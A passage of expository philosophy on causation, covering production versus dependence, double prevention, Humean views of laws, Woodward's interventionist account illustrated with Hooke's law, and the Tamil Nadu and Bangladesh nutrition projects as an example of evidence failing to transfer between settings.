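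Hall tentatively defines production, assuming that the laws are deterministic and that causes do not work backwards or across gaps in time. A set of events happening at one moment is *sufficient* for a later event if, by the laws, the later event would follow even if nothing else were happening at that moment. The set is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller selection from it would also be sufficient. If there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at every moment leading up to the effect, and the sets fit together from one moment to the next, then their members are the producers of the effect.

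When Billy fires, Suzy's loaded plane and the target ahead of it are sufficient for the bombing, because if nothing else were happening, there would be no enemy fighter for Billy to shoot. His shot therefore does not belong to the minimally sufficient set.

When two stones are in the air, there are two minimally sufficient sets, one for each stone. Hall therefore uses a simpler case, in which only Suzy throws, as a blueprint for the actual one. This approach closely resembles quasi-dependence, and the example of the soldiers who heard two orders is a problem for both. Hall also doesn't specify how closely the simpler case must match the actual one.

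Hall admits that he has no proof that causation divides this way. His arguments show that dependence conflicts with each of the three features of production, but he assumes only as a working hypothesis that those features belong together. The distinction is still useful. Suppose you care only about your team's winning, and the team is certain to win if you sit out and will probably lose if you play. If you play and it wins, you will have helped to produce the victory, which you can't do from the bench. You should still sit out, because your decision should be based on how the result depends on what you do, unless you also care about who produces it.

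A commander deciding whether to send an escort on the next mission is in a similar position. She wants to know whether the last bombing depended on Billy. A distant order can change whether it did, and this relation is the harder one to identify from a film.

### Triggers and telegrams

Hall thought production was the more central kind of causation, partly because people readily call Suzy's throw a cause but are less sure about Billy's shot. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), had already argued that causes often have no physical or intrinsic connection to their effects. One of his examples is a gun. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, so the spring uncoils and drives a striker into the cartridge, which sets off the gunpowder. The trigger's only contribution is to stop the sear from preventing the spring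 from uncoiling.

Firing a gun is therefore double prevention, and so is much of what follows. A bullet in the heart kills by stopping the heart from preventing oxygen starvation in the brain. The finger's movement on the trigger is also double prevention, since a muscle contracts when calcium stops a protein from blocking the contraction. Hall can say that these are causes in the sense of dependence. But nobody doubts that pulling a trigger causes a shot, so if people are unsure about Billy, double prevention alone cannot be the reason.

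Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, suggests that double prevention is causation only if the prevention being stopped has already begun. When someone pulls the trigger, the sear is already holding the spring back, and may have been for an hour. Skow calls this *interrupting* double prevention and counts it as causation. When Billy shoots down the enemy pilot, the pilot is not yet preventing anything. Skow calls this *blocking* double prevention and does not count it as causation. The test also gives the expected answers in other cases. If two pillars are leaning on each other and you push one away, you cause the other to fall, because the first was already holding it up. The April rain did not cause the June fire, because the lightning in May had not yet prevented anything when the rain fell.

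Some of the results are harder to accept. Judge Tally heard that a telegram was on its way to warn a man that some brothers planned to kill him. Tally wired the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed the man. The warning had not yet held the brothers back, so on Skow's account Tally's telegram was not a cause of the death, but a doctor who disconnects a dying patient from a life-support machine does cause the patient's death. Many people would judge both cases the opposite way.

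The distinction matters to an investigator, whatever we decide about the word "cause". Skow points out that anything actually holding a process back must normally be next to it. An investigator can take the gun apart to find out how the trigger set off the shot, but she needs to know something about a base hundreds of miles away to find out what difference Billy's shot made.

James Woodward has a different explanation of why people accept only some cases of double prevention as causation. He thinks they do so when the dependence is *stable*, meaning that it would still hold if the circumstances were different in many ways. For example, geneticists say without hesitation that lactose causes the bacterium *E. coli* to make the enzymes that digest it, although it does this by disabling a protein that represses the relevant genes. Skow replies with another version of the pillars. Suzy pushes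 one pillar away, but if she had not, and the room had been even slightly warmer or cooler, someone else would have pushed it. The dependence on her push is very unstable, yet her push clearly caused the other pillar to fall. This is a good objection to Woodward's claim about our judgements, but an investigator still has to find out less about the surroundings when a dependence is more stable.

### Laws as summaries

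Smoke is rising from a bonfire in a garden. No base is about to send an order, and nothing threatens to stop the smoke. Even so, Humean philosophers hold that whether the fire causes the smoke depends on what happens outside the garden.

Humeans believe that all causal facts follow from the pattern of events in the world, and that the events themselves are not causal by nature. Barry Loewer, in *Humean Supervenience* (1996), quotes Lewis's description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this view, the laws of nature only summarise the mosaic. The podcast episode *Ned Hall on Possible Worlds and the Laws of Nature* contrasts this with the opposing view that laws exist in their own right and bring about what happens next.

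On the simplest Humean theory, a bonfire in a garden causes the smoke that follows it if and only if smoke also follows every other bonfire. One smokeless bonfire on a distant planet would then mean that the garden bonfire did not cause its smoke. Daniel Pallies, in *Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic* (2019), starts from this theory because it shows the problem clearly, though no Humean now accepts it.

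In Lewis's more sophisticated theory, the laws are the truths that describe the whole mosaic with the best balance of simplicity and information. Since the laws help determine which counterfactuals are true, they also help determine what causes what. A single odd bonfire would make little difference to the best summary. But if the rest of the mosaic were different enough, the laws would be different too, and the same events in the garden might no longer be cause and effect.

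### Hawthorne's charge and Weatherson's reply

John Hawthorne, in *Why Humeans are out of their minds* (2004), argued that this cannot be right, because it conflicts with two claims about his own mind:

1. Any exact duplicate of a region that wholly contains him will contain a being with his conscious life.
2. His conscious life has causal requirements.

The first claim seems obvious to him. If he is in pain, a region where nobody is in pain is not a duplicate of his. He gives several reasons for the second claim, which Toby Friend reviews in *Why I'm not a Humean* (2021). Attending to a headache seems to require a causal relation between the headache and the attention. And a series of beings that each exist for only an instant would not add up to a conscious life unless each was causally connected to the next. If both claims are true, events elsewhere cannot remove the causal facts that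 his consciousness requires. On a Humean view they apparently can, so whether he is in pain could depend on events in another galaxy.

Brian Weatherson, in *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds* (2007), replied that the conclusion does not follow, because a property can be extrinsic in general even though some regions have it intrinsically. Weatherson's house contains no uncles, but if his brothers had children, an exact duplicate of the house would contain one, his own duplicate. Containing an uncle is therefore an extrinsic property, but the Earth, from its formation to its destruction, has it intrinsically, because any duplicate of the Earth would include his uncles and their nephew. Causal properties might be similar. A small region might have them only because of its surroundings, while a larger or more complex region has them whatever its surroundings.

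To show how this could be so, Weatherson describes a patchwork world. One large part duplicates a world with laws L₁, and another large part duplicates a world with different laws, L₂. Few simple statements are true of the whole, but "in the first region, L₁, and in the second region, L₂" summarizes it well. A Humean can accept these as laws, since they describe the mosaic simply and informatively. Weatherson thinks it would be foolish to conclude instead that the world has no laws and no causation.

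Weatherson applies this to Hawthorne's body, which contains billions of billions of particles that interact in systematic ways and has a fairly sharp boundary. If we placed a duplicate of it in a universe with quite different regularities, the best summary of that universe might still include "in this region, our laws". The causal facts inside the body would then be the same as before. He says the same about Abraham Lincoln's death. Even if shots like John Wilkes Booth's usually cured diseases in the rest of the universe, there would be enough regularity on Earth for Booth's shot to have caused Lincoln's death.

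Weatherson accepts that causation is extrinsic in general, for a reason unrelated to Humeanism. He follows Hall's argument that absences can be causes only if some causal facts about a region depend on what lies outside it. But he claims that for some regions, such as a human body or the Earth, the causal facts would stay the same wherever we put the region.

### Three strange worlds

This claim holds only if suitable laws exist in every possible world that contains a duplicate of the region. Pallies uses the smallest region that contains his own body to try to show that some of these worlds lack such laws.

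In *Solitude World*, a duplicate of this region floats in empty space and nothing else exists. In the actual world, particles constantly move in and out of the region, as they do when he breathes. In Solitude World they have nowhere to come from or go, so they appear and disappear at the region's edges. The region therefore gains and loses mass and energy, and the law that a closed system's mass and energy remain constant isn't even approximately true there. This makes "In this region, our laws" false, so it cannot be a law. That refutes Weatherson's particular proposal, but most of what happens inside the body still follows familiar patterns, so some weaker laws might preserve most of the causal facts.

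The next world is designed to rule this out. It contains billions of very different planets, one of them a duplicate of the Earth. An Author with a notebook sits at the centre, and any event she describes in it takes place on one of the planets a second later. Anyone who studied a single planet would find only that planet's patterns. But one short sentence, "whatever the Author describes takes place a second later", covers all of the planets. Pallies concludes that this sentence is a law and the separate descriptions of the planets are not.

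We can ask Lewis's question about a duplicate of the garden on one of these planets. Would there have been smoke without the bonfire? If a small miracle removes the fire, the Author's description of the smoke is still in her notebook, so the smoke still appears. The smoke depends on what she wrote, not on the fire. The fire and the smoke are both effects of her writing, just as a falling barometer and a storm are both effects of low pressure.

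In *Plenitude World*, every possible arrangement of the fundamental properties occurs somewhere. There are infinitely many copies of the bonfire with smoke, infinitely many bonfires without smoke, and infinitely many plumes of smoke without a bonfire. "Every arrangement occurs" is a very simple description of this world, and Pallies takes it to be a law. If we remove the bonfire and leave its smoke, the law is still true, because fire and smoke still occur together elsewhere. A world that keeps the smoke also has more in common with Plenitude World than one that loses it. So it seems that the smoke would have been there without the fire, and that the fire did not cause it.

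Lewis would have denied that Plenitude World is possible. Pallies answers that a more modest world would do, one that contains every arrangement of up to some very large number of objects.

The Author's world is also open to dispute. The law about the notebook does not entail the patterns on each planet, since the Author could have written other stories. A Humean could therefore say that adding "on this planet, our laws" to the summary makes it more informative and only slightly less simple. It would then be unclear what would happen without the bonfire, since one law implies that the smoke would appear and the other implies that it would not. However, Weatherson needs a successful reply for every strange world that anyone can describe, because Pallies needs only one counterexample. Friend thinks that Pallies has one, and that such worlds are hard to exclude because Humeans believe that anything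 can exist alongside anything else.

Friend goes further and concludes that, for a Humean, no region is large enough to guarantee the causal facts inside it, because even a duplicate of our whole universe could be a small part of a much larger one with different overall patterns. Friend also repairs Hawthorne's argument by weakening its first claim. The argument requires only that *some* region containing Friend, perhaps a very large one, could not be duplicated without including a conscious being.

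This dependence on distant facts differs from the one in Hall's example, where changing the order from the base changed only the circumstances, because the Author and Plenitude World change the laws. When Lewis and Hall suggested that causal processes are intrinsic, they meant intrinsic *given the laws*, and Pallies's argument doesn't refute this. An opponent of Humeanism can also resist his examples by saying that the causal relation is itself present in the garden, so that a garden where the Author makes the smoke would not be an exact duplicate of ours.

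### Recognising a banknote

Suppose that Pallies is right and that the bonfire's causing the smoke is extrinsic to the garden. It may seem to follow that a person in the garden cannot know that the fire caused the smoke. The argument would go like this:

1. Whether the fire caused the smoke depends partly on what happens outside the garden.
2. To know that something is so, a person must inspect everything it depends on.
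3. So nobody can know that the fire caused the smoke by inspecting only the garden.

The second premise is false, as the example of a banknote shows. Whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from, since even a forger's perfect copy would still be a forgery. Being genuine is therefore extrinsic to the note. Yet a cashier can tell that a note is genuine by holding it up to the light and feeling the raised print, without tracing it back to the printing works.

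Friend observes that people who watch a stone smash a window feel certain that it caused the damage, and would feel just as certain about any exact duplicate of the scene. Inferring from this that the causation must be intrinsic to the scene is as bad as the opposite inference. A cashier would be equally certain about a genuine note and a perfect forgery, but being genuine is not intrinsic to the paper.

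Weatherson rejects this sort of inference too, even though it would support his own view. We know, without having investigated the rest of the universe, that Booth's shot caused Lincoln's death. Weatherson calls it a bad mistake to conclude from this that there could be no duplicate of the Earth where the shot did not cause the death. Perhaps such duplicates are possible, but we know without evidence that we do not live in one, just as we know that we are not the victims of some elaborate deception.

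Friend suggests a more modest way for a Humean to explain such knowledge. As Beebee (2009) notes in *Causation and observation*, Hume is usually taken to have argued that we cannot observe any intrinsic causal relation. A Humean can agree, on the grounds that the facts that make something a cause are spread over the whole world. But people can still be reliably attuned to causes in their surroundings and learn about them from very little evidence, without observing everything that makes a causal claim true. Friend points out that to observe all of that, a person would have to observe the whole world and also know that there was nothing more to observe.

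The cashier is reliable, however, because notes that look and feel like that nearly always come from the official printing works. If that stopped being true, she could no longer tell by looking whether a note was genuine, even when it was.

Suppose 50 of every million notes in circulation are forgeries, and the cashier catches nine out of ten forgeries while passing every genuine note. About five forgeries per million will get through, so a note that passes has roughly a 0.0005 per cent chance of being forged. Now suppose a gang steals the official plates and paper, and one note in fifty becomes a perfect forgery. A note that passes then has at least a 2 per cent chance of being forged, about four thousand times higher than before. The chance rises because of a change in how similar notes are made elsewhere, even though her check and any particular genuine note stay the same.

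So local inspection can be enough for knowledge, but only when background conditions hold that the inspection does not establish. The cashier need not have studied those conditions, and most cashiers have not. But anyone estimating how often she is wrong would have to know how common good forgeries are, and could not learn this from the note.

How serious this is depends on the background. The person in the garden relies on the laws of combustion, which countless other fires support. She also assumes that no Author is writing the world's events in a notebook. Travelling further would not help her check this, since the Author might be responsible for whatever she saw on any planet. But the same doubt applies to all reasoning from the observed to the unobserved, so it is not a special reason to distrust local evidence.

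Nobody can know without evidence whether a particular air base was going to order an attack or a retreat, because both would be normal. An investigator who has only the film of the two planes should not say that Billy saved the mission. Going to the base may not settle the question either, because the base never sent the order and she could find only evidence of what the officers intended.

The investigator could instead look at other patrols. Suppose captured records show that the base ordered an attack on 95 of the last 100 occasions when one of its fighters was near a bomber. If this patrol was like those, and a fighter with such an order would certainly have shot Suzy down, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the bombing depended on Billy. Like the cashier, she would be relying on a regularity and would not need to know about this particular order. But if a more cautious officer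 had taken command of the base that morning, the figure would be wrong, and she could not discover this from the film.

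## A stretched spring, and causal claims that hold only within a range

An estimate drawn from a hundred patrols holds only while the enemy base keeps behaving as it did during those patrols. Many causal claims that scientists and engineers rely on have similar limits. For example, Hooke's law says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force pulling on it, but this holds only as long as the force is not too large. James Woodward uses this law to argue that a claim can be causal, and can explain things, even if it fails outside a certain range.

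Take a steel spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, hanging from a beam with a hook at its lower end. If F is the weight on the hook in newtons and x is the stretch in metres, the law is

x = F / 200

A weight of 10 newtons, about that of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, stretches the spring by 5 centimetres, and 20 newtons stretch it by 10. Suppose this spring reaches its elastic limit at 30 newtons, beyond which the metal deforms permanently.

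| Weight on the hook | Stretch by Hooke's law | Actual stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 20 newtons | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 30 newtons | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| 40 newtons | 20 cm | 27 cm, and the spring stays longer afterwards |
| 60 newtons | 30 cm | The spring snaps |

### What counts as an intervention

To find out whether the weight causes the stretch, an experimenter can change the weight and watch the spring. The change has to meet four conditions, which Woodward set out in 2003 and Evans and Shrapnel list in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*. In this example, the intervention I is the experimenter's act of loading the hook, the supposed cause X is the weight on the hook, and the supposed effect Y is the stretch.

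1. *I causes X.* Her act has to put weight on the hook. Tying a bag of sugar to it while the bag rests on a table does not.
2. *I breaks the link between X and its other causes.* Her act alone must fix the weight. If a colleague keeps adding and removing bags of his own, she has not set it to 10 newtons.
3. *I affects Y, if at all, only through X.* A weight fresh from a furnace would also warm the spring, and warm steel stretches more easily.
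4. *I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.* If she hangs the light weights in the cool of the morning and the heavy ones in the afternoon, the temperature rises along with the weight.

Medical trials often have trouble meeting the third condition. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing, but the experience of being treated helps them recover. The fourth condition can fail by coincidence, as it would if the experimenter had never thought about the temperature.

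A free human choice is neither sufficient nor necessary for an intervention. An experimenter might look at the atmospheric pressure and freely decide to set a barometer's needle to match. Storms would then follow low settings of the needle, although the needle does not cause them. A lump of snow that slides off a roof and lands on the hook, however, could meet all four conditions with nobody present.

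### Causes relative to circumstances

With interventions defined, Woodward can say what a cause is. X causes Y in background circumstances B if some intervention that changes X, made in those circumstances, would change Y or its probability. The size of the effect is a difference between two outcomes:

effect of changing X from x₁ to x₂ in B = (Y if an intervention sets X to x₂ in B) − (Y if an intervention sets X to x₁ in B)

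At room temperature, increasing the weight from 10 to 20 newtons increases the stretch from 5 to 10 centimetres, so the effect is 5 centimetres. If an oven softens the spring until its stiffness is 160 newtons per metre, the two stretches are 6.25 and 12.5 centimetres, and the same change in weight has an effect of 6.25 centimetres. The effect of the extra 10 newtons depends on the circumstances, and has no single size until they are specified.

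A backup can hide a cause from a single intervention, as Billy's stone hid the role of Suzy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a geneticist would deal with this. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group becomes active and produces the same trait whenever the first is disabled. Disabling only the first group leaves the trait unchanged, so the geneticist uses one intervention to keep the second group inactive and another to vary the first, then checks whether the trait varies. On Woodward's account, a complicated causal structure is a set of facts about what would happen under many such combinations of interventions.

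### Why failure outside the range does not matter

Woodward calls a relation *invariant* if it would still hold under some range of interventions on its variables. *Law and Explanation in Biology* (Woodward 2001) applies this to Hooke's law. For our spring, x = F/200 is invariant under interventions that set the weight anywhere from 0 to 30 newtons, but not under one that sets it to 40.

The definition requires only "some" interventions. If someone asks why the spring has stretched by 5 centimetres, we can answer that a weight of 10 newtons is hanging from it. For Woodward, this explains the stretch because we can use it with the law to work out how far the spring would have stretched under 5 newtons or 20. The explanation works whatever would happen under 60. If causal relations had to hold under every possible intervention, very few would exist outside fundamental physics, because most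 things break if pushed hard enough.

Woodward also thinks that a claim about the spring only has to be right about what would happen to that spring under different weights, even if a weaker one would already have snapped. The claim does depend on the spring's internal structure, which could have been different, but this is harmless as long as the weights in question don't change that structure. A weight of 40 newtons does change it, which is why the formula fails at that weight.

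Conversely, a regularity can hold everywhere without being causal. Every region of space contains faint radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If we could warm the radiation in one region, the other regions would stay as they were, because the uniformity comes from conditions in the early universe. We therefore cannot explain the radiation in one region by citing the radiation everywhere else. Woodward concludes that invariance involves both a threshold and a continuum. The radiation regularity falls below the threshold because no intervention on one region changes another. Hooke's law is just above it, and the fundamental laws of physics are far above it. He agrees that Hooke's law gives a rather shallow explanation. A theory of how steel deforms would give a deeper one, because it would also cover the spring's behaviour at 40 newtons and in the oven.

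Woodward had already applied these ideas to physics and the social sciences, and in the 2001 paper he extended them to biology. Under Mendel's rule of segregation, each member of a pair of genes ends up in half of an organism's eggs or sperm. Some genes are exceptions and end up in more than half, and the rule holds as widely as it does only because natural selection happened to favour it. The philosopher John Beatty inferred that the rule is not a law. Woodward replies that biologists can still use it to explain how gene frequencies change in a population, as long as those changes do not themselves disrupt the rule in that population.

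The claim that the weight makes a difference to the stretch holds over a wider range than the claim that the stretch equals F/200. At 40 newtons the formula is false, but the weight still makes a difference, and a larger one than before. The failure of a formula therefore does not show that the cause has stopped having an effect.

### Changes to the cause and changes in the background

A relation may hold over a wide range of weights but a narrow range of temperatures, or the reverse. Woodward therefore distinguishes invariance, which concerns changes to the cause, from what *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) calls stability, which concerns changes in background conditions. The earlier *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) called a causal claim *sensitive* if it would fail under modest changes in the background, and *insensitive* if it would survive them.

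He took the idea from Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. Because of the letter, one candidate got a job, another had to go elsewhere, and many people met and married partners they would otherwise never have known. Their children would not have existed without the letter and so would never have died. By Lewis's definitions, the letter was a cause of those deaths, but almost any change in the circumstances would have broken the connection. If you shoot someone at point-blank range, your victim will die unless something remarkable happens. The deaths depend on the act in both cases, but people readily call only the shooting a cause of death.

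In a case from Woodward that is closer to the earlier examples, Billy promises to throw a stone at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on Suzy's scratch, just as it would have depended on her throw if she had thrown a stone herself. But the scratch would not have broken the bottle if Billy had not made his promise, while a throw would still have broken it in a breeze, on a cold day or ten feet to the left.

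People give more weight to background changes that seem close to what actually happened. For a driver who skids on ice at 60 miles an hour, a speed of 55 is closer than 30. Removing something, such as Billy's promise, also tends to seem a smaller change than adding something new, such as a steel barrier in front of the bottle. Economists worry if a generalisation would fail when prices change, but not if it would fail only when surgeons altered everyone's brain. Woodward admits that such judgements depend on people's interests, and his answer is to specify which changes are meant. Two people can disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched and still agree that a stone thrown at it would not break the bottle behind it.

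In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe describes a case where the choice matters a great deal. Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, so she gets no education and cannot read. Knobe writes G = 1 if a person has those genes and R = 1 if the society is racist, and sets the chance that the person can read at 0.9 − 0.85RG. The genes reduce that chance from 90 per cent to 5 per cent in the racist society, but leave it at 90 per cent in a society without racism.

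By Woodward's definition, the genes are a cause of Samantha's illiteracy in her actual circumstances, because an intervention on them would change whether she could read. Yet most people would find it wrong, or at least badly misleading, to say that the genes caused her illiteracy. A belief that a racist society is improbable does not explain this judgment. Knobe supposes that people put the chance of such a society at 99 per cent. Averaged over that probability, the genes reduce the chance of literacy by about 84 percentage points, which would make them look like a powerful and reliable cause. Knobe proposes that people also think of possibilities they value, so a society without racism comes to mind even if they consider it very unlikely. Woodward agrees that values affect which changes people consider, but replies that values do not affect whether the relation would hold under those changes.

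The case also shows how heritability, a widely used statistic, can mislead. It is roughly the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. Woodward points out that illiteracy in Samantha's society would have a heritability close to 1, and that the sociologist Christopher Jencks used a similar example, with prejudice against redheads, to criticise the measure. The figure could be accurate for that society without showing that ending the racism would change it.

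### How Woodward differs from Lewis

Lewis used a small miracle to change a supposed cause without changing what led up to it, and Woodward uses an intervention for the same purpose. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, acknowledged the resemblance in a footnote. Unlike miracles, most interventions, such as hanging a bag of sugar on a hook, are ordinary events that break no laws of nature.

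Suppose a weight of 10 newtons hangs from the spring and someone clamps the spring at a stretch of 8 centimetres. The weight is still 10 newtons, even though the equation x = F/200 gives 16 newtons for that stretch. The clamp breaks the link between the stretch and its usual cause, as the second condition requires, so the stretch does not count as a cause of the weight. It does cause the force with which the spring pulls back, which rises to 16 newtons. (Woodward discusses this effect when he uses Hooke's law.) Woodward gets the direction of causation from the definition of an intervention. Lewis tried to get it from the similarity between possible worlds, but Elga's example of the egg is a problem for that approach.

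Woodward can do so because he has given up one of Lewis's aims. Lewis wanted to explain causation in non-causal terms, such as laws, particular facts and similarity. Woodward's conditions on an intervention use causal terms, so he cannot reduce causation to anything else, and he does not claim to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that his account may explain why Lewis's works as well as it does. Lewis's rules for comparing worlds look rather arbitrary, but they pick out roughly the relations that people could use to control things.

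The two accounts also disagree about some conditionals. With 10 newtons on the hook and a stretch of 5 centimetres, consider:

> If the weight were between 5 and 15 newtons, the stretch would be 5 centimetres.

For Lewis this is true because, in the actual world, the weight is in that interval and the stretch is 5 centimetres. On Woodward's reading it is false, because *every* intervention that put the weight in the interval would have to produce that stretch, and 12 newtons would produce 6 centimetres. A claim about a whole region needs Woodward's reading, since on Lewis's a single actual case would be enough to make such a conditional true.

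### Circularity, laws and other tests

The most common objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular, because it explains causes by interventions, and an intervention is something that *causes* a change in a way that meets several further causal conditions. Woodward replies that the circle is not vicious, because one can tell whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. To check that hanging up the bag of sugar qualifies, the experimenter needs to know that it does not warm the spring and that the room's temperature does not vary with the weights, but she does not need to know that weight stretches springs. The third condition requires that the act affect the stretch, "if at all", through the weight, which leaves open whether the act affects the stretch.

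Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, finds this insufficient. He argues that the account is viciously circular as a definition, so it cannot tell us what causation is or what causal claims mean. But he keeps part of it, a sufficient condition for causation, as a theory of what people can infer when they intervene. That part is enough for the experimenter with the spring. She still has to start from some causal knowledge, such as about sugar and heat, and if she tests that too, she must rely on other causal knowledge. Woodward accepts that we can test some causal claims only by assuming others.

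Another objection concerns what makes it true that 20 newtons *would* stretch the spring by 10 centimetres if nobody ever hangs that weight on it. The philosopher Stathis Psillos has argued that the answer must involve laws of nature, so Woodward needs them after all. A stronger version holds that once we have the laws, we can use them to explain causation without interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward accepts that there will normally be a deeper scientific explanation of why the counterfactual is true, in this case one about the structure of steel. But he does not accept that we must be able to state this explanation without using counterfactuals, and he thinks it an open question whether anyone can describe laws without them. This seems a fair reply to the claim that laws make interventions unnecessary, but an experimenter still needs something like a law to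 predict what will happen under weights she has not tried.

Nancy Cartwright objects that Woodward has turned one good test for causes into the meaning of the word. She calls his account "operationalist", because it seems to rule out talk of causes wherever that test is unavailable, and "monolithic", because it gives invariance under intervention priority over every other mark of causation, such as contact or the transfer of energy. Woodward answers the first charge with the example of the moon and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull on the sea without affecting the tides in some other way, since a body massive enough to shift the moon would attract the water too. But we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would be if the moon's pull were different, so the causal claim still makes sense, and astronomers can test it by observation alone. Woodward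 accepts that his account relies on a single criterion, and asks for a realistic case where another criterion clearly gives a better answer. The case of the escort pilot does not settle the matter, because although nothing passed from his guns to the bomber, people disagree about whether he was a cause of the bombing.

Cartwright has also argued that many systems are not *modular*, meaning that nobody can change one relation in them without disturbing others. Evans and Shrapnel treat modularity, like invariance, as holding only within a range. Up to 30 newtons, for example, changing the weight does not affect how the spring responds to later weights, but a weight of 40 newtons leaves the spring 7 centimetres longer. If the experimenter then goes back to 10 newtons, the hook hangs 12 centimetres below its original position instead of 5.

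### Looking for the edge

The experimenter can't work out from any of these replies where the range ends. Suppose she has tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 newtons, and all four results fit the formula exactly. They would fit equally well whether the elastic limit were 21 newtons or 200.

She could add weight a little at a time and stop at the first departure from the formula. This would find the limit, but it might ruin the spring. Or she could test other springs from the same batch. If she draws 60 at random and all of them follow the formula at 30 newtons, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty of the batch would deviate from it at that force. She would still be testing near the limit, only on different springs, and she would have to assume that hers is no different from the rest.

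An engineer could calculate the limit without putting any weight on the spring, probably from the thickness of the wire, the shape of the coil and the strength of the steel. But the figure for the steel's strength comes from a laboratory where people pulled samples until they gave way. He is using theory to apply tests that others made near the limit, and his answer can be wrong if the steel in this spring is not the kind he thinks it is.

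Limits that depend on background conditions are harder to find, because the experimenter may not know which conditions to vary. If she has always worked in the same warm room, she cannot tell from her results that the spring would become brittle in extreme cold. A researcher who compared thousands of people in Samantha's society would have the same difficulty. However carefully he matched those with the genes to those without, they would all be living under the same racism, so he could not tell from the comparison that the effect depended on it.

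The experimenter's four good results show that the weight is a cause of the stretch in the conditions of her room, and no discovery about the spring's limit could overturn that. Woodward's definition requires only that *some* change in the weight would change the stretch, and she has produced several such changes. To claim that x = F/200 for every weight from 5 to 20 newtons, she must also assume that the spring does not behave oddly between the weights she tried. What people know about steel gives her good reason to assume this. At 25 newtons she is relying entirely on that knowledge, because her own results would have been the same if the spring gave way at 21.

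## A nutrition programme that worked in one place and failed in another

Someone unsure how a spring will behave at 25 newtons can usually test it, but a government that wants to copy another country's programme often has only that country's results, and may not know what they depended on. In 1995 the World Bank agreed to lend Bangladesh money for a nutrition project based on one in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where malnutrition among small children had fallen fast. The new project weighed nearly all the children in its areas but had little effect on their weight.

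### The fall in Tamil Nadu

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project ran from 1980 to 1989. Its designers thought that most malnutrition in small children came from poor feeding and care, and that many families could feed their children better with the food they already had. In each of about 9,000 village centres, a local woman weighed children aged six months to three years once a month. When a child gained too little, the worker fed the child at the centre every day for at least three months and advised the mother on feeding at home.

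The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) counts a child as malnourished if she weighs less than 75 per cent of the standard weight for her age. From the start of the project to 1990, the malnourished share of participating children fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the district, or two to three points a year.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, and the evaluators had no fully comparable areas without the project, so they used a separate survey that covered five districts with the project and three without. Malnutrition fell by about 1.4 points a year on average in the five and about 0.7 in the three. They also estimated that rising incomes alone would have reduced malnutrition by 0.66 points a year. They concluded that the project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas together accounted for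 between half and three quarters of the improvement. The main other programme gave free meals to children from the age of two. The evaluators thought it explained little of the improvement, because most children who fall behind do so before that age.

In the one survey that covered districts both with and without the project, the improvement was only about twice as great in project districts, though the evaluators wrote that it was several times greater. The best district without the project also did better than two of the five with it. The timing is more convincing, because malnutrition across the state hardly changed between 1977 and 1983, and most of the fall came afterwards, as the project spread. So there is fairly good evidence that the project helped, but much weaker evidence of how much. It still had a very high reputation, and Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*,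 called it one of very few programmes in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period.

### The copy in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project worked in villages from 1996 to 2002, and by the end it covered 59 of the country's 480 subdistricts. As in Tamil Nadu, local women weighed children every month, gave extra food to those who were doing badly, and advised mothers. The project also fed malnourished pregnant women. The planners hoped to reduce severe malnutrition among children under two by 40 per cent.

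At first the project seemed to be succeeding. Workers weighed more than 90 per cent of the children at least occasionally, and the project's own records showed large falls in severe malnutrition. The Bank began preparing a national version before it had the results of the first proper evaluation.

Surveys that included areas without the project gave much less favourable results. For example, pregnant women in project areas gained as much weight as the planners had hoped, but so did women in the comparison areas. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007) compared changes in the project areas with changes elsewhere, and matched children in the project with similar children outside it. World Bank staff had rated the project's outcome "satisfactory", but the Bank's evaluation department lowered this to "moderately unsatisfactory" in its *Project Performance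 Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005).

The same department's wider study of child health in Bangladesh, the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, attributes most of the country's progress in nutrition to larger rice harvests. Its abstract gives the project "a small role, if any". The evaluators estimated that giving rice to families with children would have saved lives at half the cost.

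The project's extra food did help the most malnourished children. Living in a project area made a woman about 7 per cent more likely to know a given piece of advice about feeding, and taking a full part in the activities made her 10 to 23 per cent more likely. But many women who knew and agreed with the advice did not follow it.

### Who decided what the children ate

The evaluators found a "weak link" between the advice and the children's meals. The project gave its advice to mothers, but in Bangladesh husbands and often mothers-in-law share decisions about food and health. The Bank's planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. Women in the more conservative subdistricts were less likely to take part, especially if they lived with their mothers-in-law.

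Nancy Cartwright, the critic of Woodward's account, made the two projects a well-known example in discussions of evidence and policy. In a 2012 book with Jeremy Hardie, she argued that the mother's control over the family's food was a support factor for the advice, as oxygen is for a struck match. Mothers in Tamil Nadu mostly had this control, and mothers in Bangladesh often didn't. On this diagnosis, the planners learned from Tamil Nadu that "advising mothers improves children's diets", which was true there but false in Bangladesh. They needed the claim that "advising whoever controls the food improves children's diets", which may have been true in both places.

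This is plausible, but the evaluators also found other problems:

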